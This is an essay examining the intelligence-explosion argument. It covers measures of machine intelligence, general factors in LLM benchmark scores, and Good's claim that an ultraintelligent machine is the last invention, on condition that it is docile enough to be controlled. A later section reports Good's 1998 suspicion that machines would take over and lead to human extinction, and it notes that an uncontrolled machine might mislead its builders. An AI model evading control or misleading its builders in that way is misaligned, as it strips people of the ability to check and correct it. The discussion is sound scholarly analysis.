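An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has slightly less than a millionth. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, has a very low Υ because it earns a high reward in chess, which has a small weight, and almost nothing elsewhere. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation, because that program can learn a little in a huge number of environments. They did not know how high a person would score, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

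The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Legg and Hutter note that ordinary intelligence tests already reward it. Almost everyone continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial that fits the same four numbers gives 58. But defining intelligence by a preference for simple explanations goes much further than rewarding that preference on a test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and decision making in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments that can be described in fewer than 100 bits, although almost all environments need more.

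Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can find *K* for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as computable only asymptotically, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test. This doesn't invalidate the definition, since one can often estimate what one cannot compute. The measure's dependence on a programming language is a more serious problem.

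### How the choice of reference machine changes the ranking

The length of the shortest program depends on the language or, in Legg and Hutter's terms, on the reference machine that runs it. Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. On one machine, the maze takes 5 bits to describe and the card game takes 10. On another, whose designer included the card game as a built-in command, the maze takes 10 bits and the card game takes 5. Agent P earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 in the card game, while agent Q earns 0.2 in the maze and 0.9 in the card game.

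| | P's score | Q's score |
|---|---|---|
| First machine | 0.9/32 + 0.2/1,024 = 0.028 | 0.2/32 + 0.9/1,024 = 0.007 |
| Second machine | 0.9/1,024 + 0.2/32 = 0.007 | 0.2/1,024 + 0.9/32 = 0.028 |

P is four times as intelligent as Q on the first machine and a quarter as intelligent on the second, although neither agent has changed.

The choice of machine can greatly change the weight that Legg and Hutter's formula gives an environment. By a well-known theorem, changing the machine changes any program's minimum length by at most a fixed number of bits, because one machine can simulate the other. That difference hardly matters when someone compresses a long file, but the formula uses the length as an exponent, so a shift of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

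In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence, a measure Hutter co-invented, is "entirely subjective". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that allowing only "natural" machines, for example those that a short program on some standard machine can simulate, does not restore objectivity, because the standard machine must still be chosen.

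### Intelligence for which problems?

Giving every environment the same weight would not help either. Suppose a program has to predict the next digit in sequences of zeros and ones. For every sequence in which its guess is right, another is identical up to that point but continues with the other digit. Averaged over all possible sequences, every predictor is right exactly half the time. This is a simple case of the "no free lunch" theorem.

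The software engineer François Chollet, then at Google, used the theorem in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that general intelligence does not exist, because every mind is fitted to the problems of its own situation. He suggested that a newly formed human brain in the body of an octopus might not survive more than a few days. Children who grow up without human company do not develop normal human abilities. In his view, most of what people can do depends on a civilisation of books, tools and other people, and a better brain on its own would achieve little.

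Yudkowsky replied that year that the theorem gives equal weight to every possible world, and almost all of those worlds are random. The actual world is highly ordered, and a mind that is good at finding its regularities can use them on very different problems. Human brains evolved for life on the savannah, yet people used them to reach the Moon, and chimpanzees have done nothing comparable.

Yudkowsky was right that the theorem rules out only an ability to solve every conceivable problem, which nobody needs. Chollet's point about situations is harder to dismiss, because a person without a civilisation could not have reached the Moon. But chimpanzees raised in human families did not learn mathematics, so the brain matters as well as the surroundings. Both men could accept that intelligence is relative to some range of problems, but they disagreed about how wide that range is and how much a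 single improvement helps across it.

Chollet offered a measure of his own in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He distinguished skill from intelligence because, as Krakauer summarises the argument, a developer can buy skill with enough training data, without the system having any general ability to reason. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. Leaving out some details, his formula averages over the tasks a ratio of this kind:

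difficulty of generalising to the new task ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Suppose two programs reach the same standard in an unfamiliar game, one after 10 hours of practice and the other after 10,000. They are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent, provided it did not start with more relevant knowledge. Chollet published a test based on this principle, ARC, in which the test-taker infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

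This definition captures something that a table of exam results misses, but its proviso is hard to apply to a language model trained on a large part of the internet. Outsiders rarely know what the training data included, so they can't easily tell whether a task is new to the model or how much prior knowledge to subtract. The result also depends on which tasks go into the average. Chollet accepted this. He held that a measurement of intelligence means something only relative to a stated range of tasks, and he proposed using roughly the range that people deal with.

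### When one mind can outrank another

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, argued in his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that intelligence has many dimensions, so minds cannot be ranked on a single scale and "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel, for instance, can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which few people could do.

A small example shows what he was worried about. System X scores 90 in mathematics and 30 in biology, while system Y scores 60 and 70. If the two subjects count equally, Y is ahead by 65 to 60. If mathematics counts three times as much as biology, X is ahead by 75 to 62.5. Which system is more intelligent therefore depends on how much weight somebody chooses to give each subject, just as Legg and Hutter's measure depends on the choice of reference machine.

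Now add system Z, which scores 95 in mathematics and 75 in biology. It beats both of the others under any weights. Kelly's conclusion therefore holds only when each mind is better than the other at something. Even then, the ranking may barely depend on the weights. People are so far ahead of squirrels in most intellectual tasks that only a scale that gave almost all its weight to finding acorns would put the squirrel first. So it matters how often two minds each beat the other at something in practice, and there is now plenty of data on this for AI systems.

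### One main factor in AI test scores

Researchers test language models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems in areas such as mathematics, science and programming. To look for a general factor, they apply Spearman's method with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac did this in 2024 with an unusually large sample. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) both used results from the company Artificial Analysis. Krakauer collected published scores for models released between 2019 and 2025. In all four studies, one dimension accounts for most of the variation, usually a larger share than *g* accounts for among people.

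| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variance on the main dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The studies used different methods, so small differences between the percentages mean little. Zhu also counts the same model at different effort settings as separate entries. The share falls to about half in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an Epoch AI analysis that includes tests of vision and computer use. Its wider variety of tests probably explains part of the drop.

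Researchers disagree about how many further factors there are. One study of 29 models found three, labelled reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Another study, of 60 models, found eight. Zhu observes that the number depends on the rule for deciding which factors to keep as well as on the data.

A large first factor among models may also have a more mundane explanation than one among people. If children aged 5 to 15 take reading, arithmetic and running tests, all the scores will correlate because older children do better at everything. Age has the same effect among models. Krakauer notes that early models are bad at everything and late ones good at everything, that they share much of their training data, and that companies tune them to do well on known benchmarks.

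Zhu found that release date accounts for about half of the variation in the main factor. Removing the date trend lowered that factor's share of what the benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the sample is too small to be sure the share fell. In Krakauer's data, the same correction lowered the main dimension's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, finds that the dominant factor in an older set of models is largely a proxy for their size. Correcting for date or size may remove too much, because newer and larger models really are more capable, but a substantial general factor remains even after these corrections.

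In a more demanding test, Zhu predicted scores on benchmarks that the calculation had not used. The average of a model's other scores predicted 77% of the variance on four benchmarks of professional and multi-step work. Using three factors instead of the average raised this to 81%, but the gain disappeared with a different family of prediction methods. A single number is thus a good guide to how a model will do on a similar test, and a few more numbers may improve the prediction slightly.

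Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce scores like these. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do everything. If one team adds ten points to a company's mathematics score each year and another team, working independently, adds ten points in biology, the two scores will correlate perfectly across the company's models, although neither improvement helped the other. The dispute over *g* was similar, but Thomson attributed the correlations to overlapping components, whereas the contingent explanation attributes them to the development budget.

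*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests a reason to lean towards the deep world. Language models all start by learning to predict internet text, and this shared objective may dominate their performance on many tests. Epoch AI leans slightly the other way, partly because companies spend heavily on training data for particular industries. One could test the two ideas on a task unlike anything in the training data, but outsiders do not know what those data contain.

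### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

Epoch's index assumes that one number is good enough. It came out of a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed to compare models that never took the same tests. They borrowed it from school examinations, where different pupils may sit papers of different difficulty. The expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

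score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point.

Overlapping results make it possible to compare models that have no test in common. For example, an easy and a hard benchmark might both have a slope of 0.1. An old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. A middle model scores 88% on the easy benchmark, which puts it 20 points above the old model. It scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so the hard benchmark is also 20 points above the easy one. A new model scores 88% on the hard benchmark, which puts it 20 points above the middle model and 40 points above the old one.

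Ho and colleagues fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible combinations. The current version uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and gives each model a range of plausible values as well as a best estimate. To be included, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near either end reveal little about its strength.

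The formula doesn't fix the zero point or the size of a point, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The same gain in points can raise scores on different tests by very different amounts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty but different slopes. When a model improves from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, the current name for Chollet's original puzzles.

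Epoch AI treats a ten-point gain as equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but that equality comes from the shape of the curve in the formula. When the index first appeared, a gain of about five points corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Walsh's warning about scales applies here too, since the same progress is linear in index points and exponential in hours. The index is much better at ranking models than at showing whether progress is speeding up in an absolute sense.

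### Where uneven abilities break the pattern

Ho and colleagues say that no single number can fully capture what a model can do, and that they chose one for simplicity. It works well overall, with predictions accounting for an average of 81% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 results. But some of the errors are systematic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

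The same split appears when Epoch AI removes the general dimension and looks for the next largest. Models at one end are good at operating software and carrying out long tasks, but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest scores were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI, so Epoch named the dimension "Claudiness". The dimension is only borderline distinguishable from chance, but it matches what Anthropic is known to have worked on. If a company's priorities do show up in the scores, improvement in one area does not automatically carry over to the rest.

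Krakauer argues that models are becoming more specialised over time. On four benchmarks, the main dimension accounted for 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It accounted for 64% among models released from September 2024, when companies began to train models to reason at length before answering. The second figure is based on only four models, and Krakauer accepts that it cannot confirm a second factor.

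He also subtracted the main dimension from the scores on five benchmarks and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor, but the subtraction nearly guarantees the result. When five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the main dimension, each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, and five equally variable quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25. Two correlations that stayed positive are more informative, 0.59 between competition mathematics and graduate-level science and 0.53 between school arithmetic and short programming problems, though with only 19 models even these might not hold in a larger sample.

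An index can also hide uneven abilities by leaving out tests of some skills. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the general index contains almost no tests of computer security, so Epoch had to add 34 benchmarks to build a separate cyber index. Epoch also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low general score despite being very capable in its own field, and that developers can raise a model's score by training for the benchmarks.

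The pattern fails most clearly when the comparison includes people. Ordinary people solve nearly all the puzzles in ARC-AGI but do little better than guessing on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Many language models have done well on GPQA and badly on the puzzles. Epoch's formula cannot fit both groups on one scale because it gives each benchmark only one difficulty, and the puzzles are easier than the science questions for people but harder for these models.

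## Does the argument need intelligence to be one quantity?

If people and machines each keep an advantage in some fields, the phrase "more intelligent than its creator" may have no definite meaning. Some steps of the explosion argument would then fail, but others don't depend on a scale of intelligence.

### Better than everyone at everything

Good's 1965 definition does not require intelligence to be measured on a single scale. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person in all intellectual activities, so the two can be compared activity by activity without adding up the results. The machine comes out ahead however the activities are weighted, a relation mathematicians call dominance. Kelly's objection that minds have many dimensions leaves the definition intact, but it suggests the definition will be hard to satisfy, since a machine fails to qualify if any person still outperforms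 it in even one activity.

The word "far" requires some idea of distance, but only within one activity, where a handicap can often measure it. A chess player who still wins after giving up a queen is far ahead. Deciding what counts as a separate activity is harder. If remembering one's own schooldays is an intellectual activity, some person will always beat the machine at something. Good presumably had a shorter list of activities in mind, and his argument only requires that it include designing machines.

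A machine that dominates humans in every intellectual activity is also better at designing machines, whether or not intellectual abilities usually go together. But this definition makes the premise that somebody will build such a machine very demanding. Once it exists, the loop requires each machine to be a better designer than the last, but not to be better at other activities, such as writing poetry.

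Dominance alone doesn't establish an "explosion", because the word describes a rate. Anyone who uses it has to say how much better each machine is, or at least how quickly the improvements come.

### Rankings and numbers

Chalmers's chain, in which every machine is at least 1.1 times as intelligent as its creator, needs a scale on which such ratios make sense. A ranking, or ordinal measure, gives only the order, like the finishing order of a race. A cardinal measure, such as the runners' times, also gives the size of the differences. For ratios to make sense, the scale must have a meaningful zero as well. Epoch's index has none, so GPT-5's score of 150 does not make it 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scores 130.

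Ord points out that even if everyone agreed on how to rank all AI systems by intelligence, they could still disagree about which numbers to assign. In chess, for example, each player can be given a strength so that a player three times as strong as another has odds of 3 to 1 of beating them. The Elo rating is a logarithmic scale of this strength, on which a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. If a program starts level with an opponent and gains 100 points a year, its rating rises linearly, but its odds against that opponent rise exponentially, to 10 to 1 after four years and 100 to 1 after eight. Both descriptions are correct, and Ord finds it unclear which better describes progress in chess.

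Claims that progress is faster than exponential have the same weakness. Suppose a system's score goes from 10 to 100, 10,000 and 100 million in successive years, squaring each time. The base-10 logarithms of these scores are 1, 2, 4 and 8, which is exponential growth. The same progress is therefore exponential or faster than exponential depending on whether it is measured by the logarithms or the scores.

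Singular growth is less sensitive to the choice of measure. Ord calls two measures "similar" if, whenever one grows without bound, so does the other. A quantity and its logarithm are similar. If the quantity passes every level before a certain date, its logarithm does too, only more slowly, so a singularity on one measure is a singularity on the other. Switching between similar measures can therefore change whether growth counts as faster than exponential, but not whether it counts as singular. Whether growth is singular is the less useful distinction, however. Ord expects explosive progress to stop short of singular growth, because generation times cannot shrink to zero. Most of the realistic possibilities are not singular, so the choice of scale still affects how they are described.

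Some measures of the same system grow very differently. Engineers often record a system's mean time between failures, which can become infinite, while its reliability can only reach 100%. If a program does one task an hour and gets 10% of them wrong, and its error rate then falls by one percentage point a month, its reliability rises steadily from 90% to 100% over ten months, while its mean time between failures goes from ten hours to infinity.

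| Month | Reliability | Mean time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 hours |
| 5 | 95% | 20 hours |
| 9 | 99% | 100 hours |
| 10 | 100% | infinite |

Reliability rises in a straight line, while the time between failures follows the kind of curve that theorists of the intelligence explosion draw. Ord compares this to Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole, which contained an infinity at the event horizon, the black hole's outer boundary. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from the coordinates Schwarzschild had used. The infinity at the centre remains in any coordinates.

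METR's time horizon somewhat resembles a mean time between failures. Ord argues that if it went to infinity, AI systems could do the kinds of computer work in METR's test at any length with perfect reliability, but might still be less creative than people or need far more examples to learn something new. He also doubts that improvement on such a measure could drive singular growth, because it records how long a system can keep working, while a singularity requires the self-improvement loop to get faster.

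Cunningham and colleagues partly avoid the problem by using capability only as an intermediate step. Their test for a self-sustaining loop starts and ends with algorithmic efficiency, which one can express as a ratio of amounts of compute. If Epoch halved the size of its capability points, each doubling of efficiency would add twice as many points, and each point would add half as much to research effort. The product of the two effects would stay the same, so the strength of the loop does not depend on how anyone scales capability, although a claim that capability itself is accelerating still does.

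### An ability that amplifies itself

In 2010, Chalmers restated the argument in terms of two abilities, *G* and *H*, instead of intelligence. *G* is an ability, such as programming, that systems can use to create systems with more of it. *H* is an ability people care about, such as a particular kind of reasoning. His premises are that *G* amplifies itself, starting with us, and that *H* rises with *G*.

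To make the first premise exact, let *G*′ be the highest level of *G* in any system that a given system can create. *G* amplifies itself if people can create something with more *G* than they have, and if from then on a system with δ times as much *G* as another has at least δ times as much *G*′. Suppose people are at level 1 and can create a system at 1.2. That system has 1.2 times our *G*, so it can create one at 1.44 or better, which can create one at 1.73. After 26 generations, *G* has grown more than a hundredfold. This is the proportionality thesis again, applied to one ability instead of to intelligence as a whole, and diminishing returns could undermine it in the same way.

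The second premise requires only what Chalmers calls loose tracking, in which for any level of *H*, however high, there is a level of *G* above which every system reaches it. That is enough for his conclusion that *H* will eventually far exceed the human level, absent defeaters, but it allows *H* to rise extremely slowly and fall far behind *G*. In the following cases, *G* and *H* both start at 1, *G* grows by 20% per generation, and a generation takes a month.

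| How *H* depends on *G* | *G* needed for a 100-fold rise in *H* | Generations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *H* = *G* | 100 | 26 | 2 years |
| *H* = *G*^(2/3) | 1,000 | 38 | 3 years |
| *H* = 1 + log₁₀ *G* | 10⁹⁹ | 1,251 | 104 years |
| *H* = 2 − 1/*G* | impossible | – | – |

Chalmers mentions a case like the second, where a thousandfold rise in *G* brings a hundredfold rise in *H*. The third case also satisfies his premise, but *H* takes a century to improve a hundredfold, which is not an explosion. In the last case, *H* rises whenever *G* does, so the two abilities always rank systems in the same order, but *H* never doubles.

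Correlations among today's benchmark scores therefore cannot settle the matter. They show that abilities have risen together across existing models, but in Epoch AI's "contingent" world this happened only because companies paid to improve each ability separately. In that world, machine designers that worked only on *G* would not improve *H*.

Chalmers has a good reply to part of this worry. *G* does not have to correlate with *H*, only with the ability to create systems that have *H*. His example is happiness. There is little reason to expect brilliant designers to be happy, but they might be good at designing happy systems, either as successors or as a sideline. Similarly, a machine that knows no biology might build a second machine that learns it. This makes the link much more plausible, but somebody has to want the second machine, and its designer needs data and some way to test the result.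 The link needs to hold for only one type of system that people can build, and only for as many generations as it takes.

The new version still needs numbers, since it compares ratios of *G*, and Chalmers admits that if the argument succeeds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled one. Rescaling can also make the argument succeed where it had failed. The machines whose levels approach 120 but never pass it scored 100, 200, 400 and 800 on the artificial scale. On that scale each machine creates one twice as good as itself, so *G* amplifies itself perfectly. But if *H* is the number of diseases the machines can cure, it will hardly rise, which shows that the growth in *G* comes from the choice of scale. A defender can choose almost any scale for *G*, provided that *H* is something people can recognise and count without using that scale.

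The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure people devise will be so centred on human beings that it distorts what it is meant to measure. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion in what it measures would matter a great deal. That reply works well for *H* but less well for *G*, because a measure of *G* has to reflect what helps a machine design another machine, whether or not people value it.

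### Narrow acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues model the gap between *G* and *H* economically. They divide capability into a narrow part, which helps improve algorithms, and a broad part, which produces goods and services. Only the narrow part feeds back into research, so algorithmic efficiency could accelerate even if broad ability does not.

How fast broad ability grows depends on how much of each efficiency gain carries over to it, and on whether that share shrinks. In the fast worked case of Jones's equation, efficiency grows at a rate proportional to its own value raised to the power 1.2, so each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. Suppose the first doubling also raises broad ability by 20%. If every later doubling does the same, broad ability accelerates too. But if that percentage gain shrinks by a fifth with each doubling, it shrinks faster than the doubling time does,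 so broad ability's percentage growth rate falls.

| Doubling of efficiency | Time taken | Gain in broad ability | Gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 20% | 1.7% |
| Second | 10.4 months | 16% | 1.5% |
| Third | 9.1 months | 12.8% | 1.4% |

Under Cunningham and colleagues' condition, broad ability accelerates only if the exponent plus a term they call the superelasticity is above 1. The superelasticity measures how quickly the effect of efficiency on broad ability changes as efficiency rises. Here it is about −0.32 and the sum is about 0.88, so the growth of broad ability slows while efficiency accelerates. Broad ability never exceeds about 2.6 times its starting level, even when the equation for efficiency reaches infinity. In Chalmers's terms, *G* explodes but does not even loosely track *H*.

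Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring broad ability in this model by its economic value, which gives it a natural unit that an index of intelligence lacks. This makes the prediction testable in principle, though price is a poor measure of abilities that nobody pays for.

They think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, and AI learns fastest where a program can check the answer. AI might solve old problems in mathematics and find new materials through computational chemistry while progressing slowly in messier fields. Ord similarly argues that, even with unlimited compute, it is unclear whether current methods would produce systems that excel where no algorithm can judge the quality of the work.

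Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that dividing abilities so cleanly is a strong simplification. Progress in one ability could also spread to others. A system working only to raise its benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning after release, which could soon make AI better at nearly everything. This would be an example of Chalmers's indirect link, since the narrow system would not need broad abilities to create a system that had them.

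### Is a faster mind more intelligent?

Chalmers stipulates that a system that only becomes faster does not become more intelligent. He says an explosion of speed and an explosion of intelligence could each happen without the other. Marcus Hutter, the co-inventor of the universal measure of intelligence, took up the distinction in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), one of 26 commentaries on Chalmers's article. Chalmers counts him among the four commentators who wholeheartedly thought an explosion likely.

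Hutter asked what people inside and outside an accelerating society would observe. If a whole simulated world of artificial minds runs faster, its inhabitants notice no change in one another. A conversation takes as long as before by their own clocks, and nobody seems any cleverer. Outside observers see the society achieve more and more each day, until they can no longer follow it. If only one mind speeds up, it has longer to think before each move, so it will usually do better, and the others may well call it more intelligent.

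The measure Hutter devised with Legg is based on the rewards an agent earns over successive turns, regardless of how long it thinks about each turn. By that standard, a faster copy is exactly as intelligent as the original. There is a good reason to leave speed out. Vinge asked in 1993 whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. It presumably would not, so at least some differences between minds are not differences of speed.

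The outside view is the relevant one, however, for an explosion defined by its pace. If a simulated research team ran a thousand times as fast as a human team of equal ability, it would finish three years of thinking in about 26 hours. Progress could be explosive even if nobody on the simulated team were more intelligent than the people they replaced. The speedup applies only to work done inside the simulation, so a three-month training run on ordinary chips would feel to the team like 250 years of waiting.

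Speed can also account for most of what looks like an explosion of intelligence. In one of Chalmers's examples, each machine needs two years of its own time to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. If speed stayed the same, ten generations would take 20 years and make the machines 2.6 times as intelligent. With the doublings in speed, the same ten generations take about 34 hours less than four years, and infinitely many more would fit into those 34 hours. Chalmers adds that the laws of physics would stop any real process before the four-year mark. He also thinks that a limited gain in intelligence, together with a large gain in speed, would have at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

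### If intelligence is many things

If intelligence has no single scale, this most weakens the version of the argument in which a chain of fixed ratios leads to a machine with 100 times human intelligence, because "100 times" has no meaning until somebody names an ability and a unit. Bostrom's equation for *I* has the same problem, and so does any prediction that intelligence as such will become infinite.

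Chan and colleagues' definition, in which years of progress happen within months, holds up much better because it requires only a ranking of ability levels and the dates when systems reach them. Suppose that without AI's help, researchers would have brought systems to one level of programming ability in 2030 and a higher level in 2035. If AI-assisted research makes the same progress in five months, it is 12 times as fast. That factor is the same whether the two levels have scores of 100 and 110 or 1 and a million, because changing the scores doesn't change the dates as long as the order is preserved. But nobody can observe how fast research would have gone without AI, so the comparison depends on extending an earlier trend.

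If intelligence is several abilities, each has its own ranking and its own speed-up factor. Research might go 12 times as fast in programming and twice as fast in biology, and there would be no fact about how fast "intelligence" was improving overall. There could still be an explosion in programming without one in biology. In 1962 Good wrote that he expected an explosive development in science, which fits this case better than his famous 1965 phrase, "intelligence explosion."

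His loop also remains possible if design ability replaces *G*. How much other abilities would improve with it depends on what designing AI requires. If skill at a few checkable optimisation problems is enough, the loop could start early, while people remain ahead in many other fields. If designing AI also takes judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing, the loop will be harder to start, but a machine that could keep it going would already have some of the broader abilities that the narrow model leaves out.

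## Would it be the last invention people need to make?

Good wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention "that man need ever make", provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The word "need" leaves people free to go on inventing, just as they still bake bread although shops sell it. The phrase "last invention" can express three different claims:

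- People need not invent, because machines will supply the inventions they want.
- People cannot usefully invent, because machines will do it better or more cheaply.
- People will no longer be there to invent.

Good claimed only that people would no longer need to invent. That could be false even if human inventors had become useless. If machines outdid everyone at invention but worked only for their owners, or only for themselves, nobody would pay for a human invention, yet many people would still lack things they need.

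People often quote the sentence without its condition. The organism.earth page *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* puts a full stop where the condition should begin, and also includes a restatement in which Good himself left the condition out. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat includes the condition in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, and infers that Good did not expect people to know how to control such a machine.

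Good's condition that the machine be docile leaves people with some inventing to do. A machine that is not docile might give them instructions that do not work, so its builders have to make it docile, or find a way to check what it tells them, before they can rely on it for anything else. If they fail, people will need at least one more invention, a means of control, and the machine may not help them.

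### What Good thought the machine was worth

The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden argued that building a machine as intelligent as a person is pointless, because people can produce human brains more easily by having children. In a passage that Barrat quotes, Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that a machine costing twice as much would be ultraintelligent.

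To estimate the machine's value, Good started from another author's claim that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. He suggested that the machine would be worth a million times as much, or a "megakeynes". This comes to 10¹⁷ pounds, many thousands of times what the whole world then produced in a year, so it cannot be a market price. It mostly reflects the value Good placed on human survival, which he thought the machine would make much more likely.

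Good also admitted that the value might be negative. If saving humanity is worth a megakeynes and destroying it would be an equal loss, the machine is worth building only if it is more likely to save people than to destroy them. (This ignores what would happen to people without the machine.) Good's estimate therefore depends almost entirely on his condition that the machine can be kept under control.

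In 1962 Good expected the machines to cause overpopulation, by eliminating disease, and unemployment, through the robots they designed, so they would also need to give political and economic advice to compensate. He wanted there to be only one such machine eventually, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he thought the two machines would presumably hold a summit conference and decide to merge.

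### His change of mind

In 1998, at age 82, Good reversed the 1965 paper's opening claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He wrote a short third-person biography of himself when the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award that year, but nobody read it aloud at the ceremony. His former assistant Leslie Pendleton later gave Barrat a copy.

Good later wrote that the opening sentence was his view "during the Cold War" and that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

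In the passage Barrat quotes, Good changed his view of how the intelligence explosion would end, but he did not withdraw his argument that machines would design better machines. Pendleton remembered this as a change of mind about the explosion itself, which goes further than the passage supports. In 1962 Good had expected rival machines to make peace, but by 1998 he thought rivalry between countries would stop anyone from holding the machines back. On this later view, the machine might be the last invention because it leads to human extinction.

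The note shows what Good came to believe, but it is weak evidence about machines because he gave his reason in one sentence and called his conclusion a suspicion. Whether people could reverse a takeover is also a separate question from whether they would still need to invent anything.

### What invention takes besides thought

Even a perfect inventor has to find out whether its ideas work, and an Anthropic test shows how much of that time is spent thinking. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders, and beat human experts*, Claude analysed measurements of a chemical sample and produced its report within 25 minutes. The laboratory's own report had arrived four days after the first measurement. Claude put the sample's purity at 96.4%, and the laboratory had found 96.33%.

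A chemist needs only 30 minutes to an hour for such an analysis, so at most about 35 minutes of the difference came from faster analysis. The rest of the four days presumably went on further measurements and waiting until a chemist was free. A machine could remove the wait, but not the time the measurements take. Anthropic reported these results itself.

Slow experiments limit how fast machines can invent, but people do not have to do the inventing for that reason, because a machine can wait for the results of a clinical trial just as a person can. Until the machine's treatment arrives, however, patients depend on treatments that people have devised. So the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need only if they can wait for its inventions without serious harm.

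An editor's note printed with Good's 1962 essay suggests a more lasting role for people. Human scientists might keep an advantage in some fields because they get clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language. The editor's example was psychical research, which now seems a poor example, but the idea also applies to ordinary inventions. A person with arthritis knows from experience which tools hurt to hold. However, that person could describe the pain to a machine or test its designs, which would be useful but would not make them the inventor.

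### Useful work beside a better inventor

People might still be useful as inventors even if a machine were better at every kind of invention. Economists explain this by comparative advantage, the principle that it pays to specialise in whatever one gives up least to do. Suppose a machine and a person can each produce the following in a year:

| | If all the time goes on chips | If all the time goes on kitchen tools |
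|---|---|---|
| Machine | 1,000 designs | 100 designs |
| Person | 1 design | 1 design |

The machine gives up ten chip designs for every kitchen tool it designs, while the person gives up only one. If the person designs a kitchen tool instead, the machine can design ten more chips. The person's work is therefore useful even though the machine is 100 times better at designing kitchen tools.

The argument depends on the machine's time being scarce. If anyone can run another copy for $5,000 a year, the person's year of work, which replaces a hundredth of a copy's year, is worth $50. In Hanson's 1998 model, human wages likewise fall along with the price of computers. If explaining the task and checking the result takes the machine more than about four days, the person's help has negative value, because the machine could design the tool itself in less time.

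Comparative advantage therefore shows that people can go on inventing usefully while machine time is expensive, but not that they could make a living from it. For most practical purposes, people can no longer invent usefully once machine time is cheap enough.

### How fast do ideas become technology?

Good expected medicine to "make giant strides every month" once machines tackled its hardest problems. Two publications from 2025 reach very different conclusions about whether progress could be nearly that fast.

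In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Their main reason is that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total intellectual work done by AI is, by their estimate, growing hundreds of times as fast.

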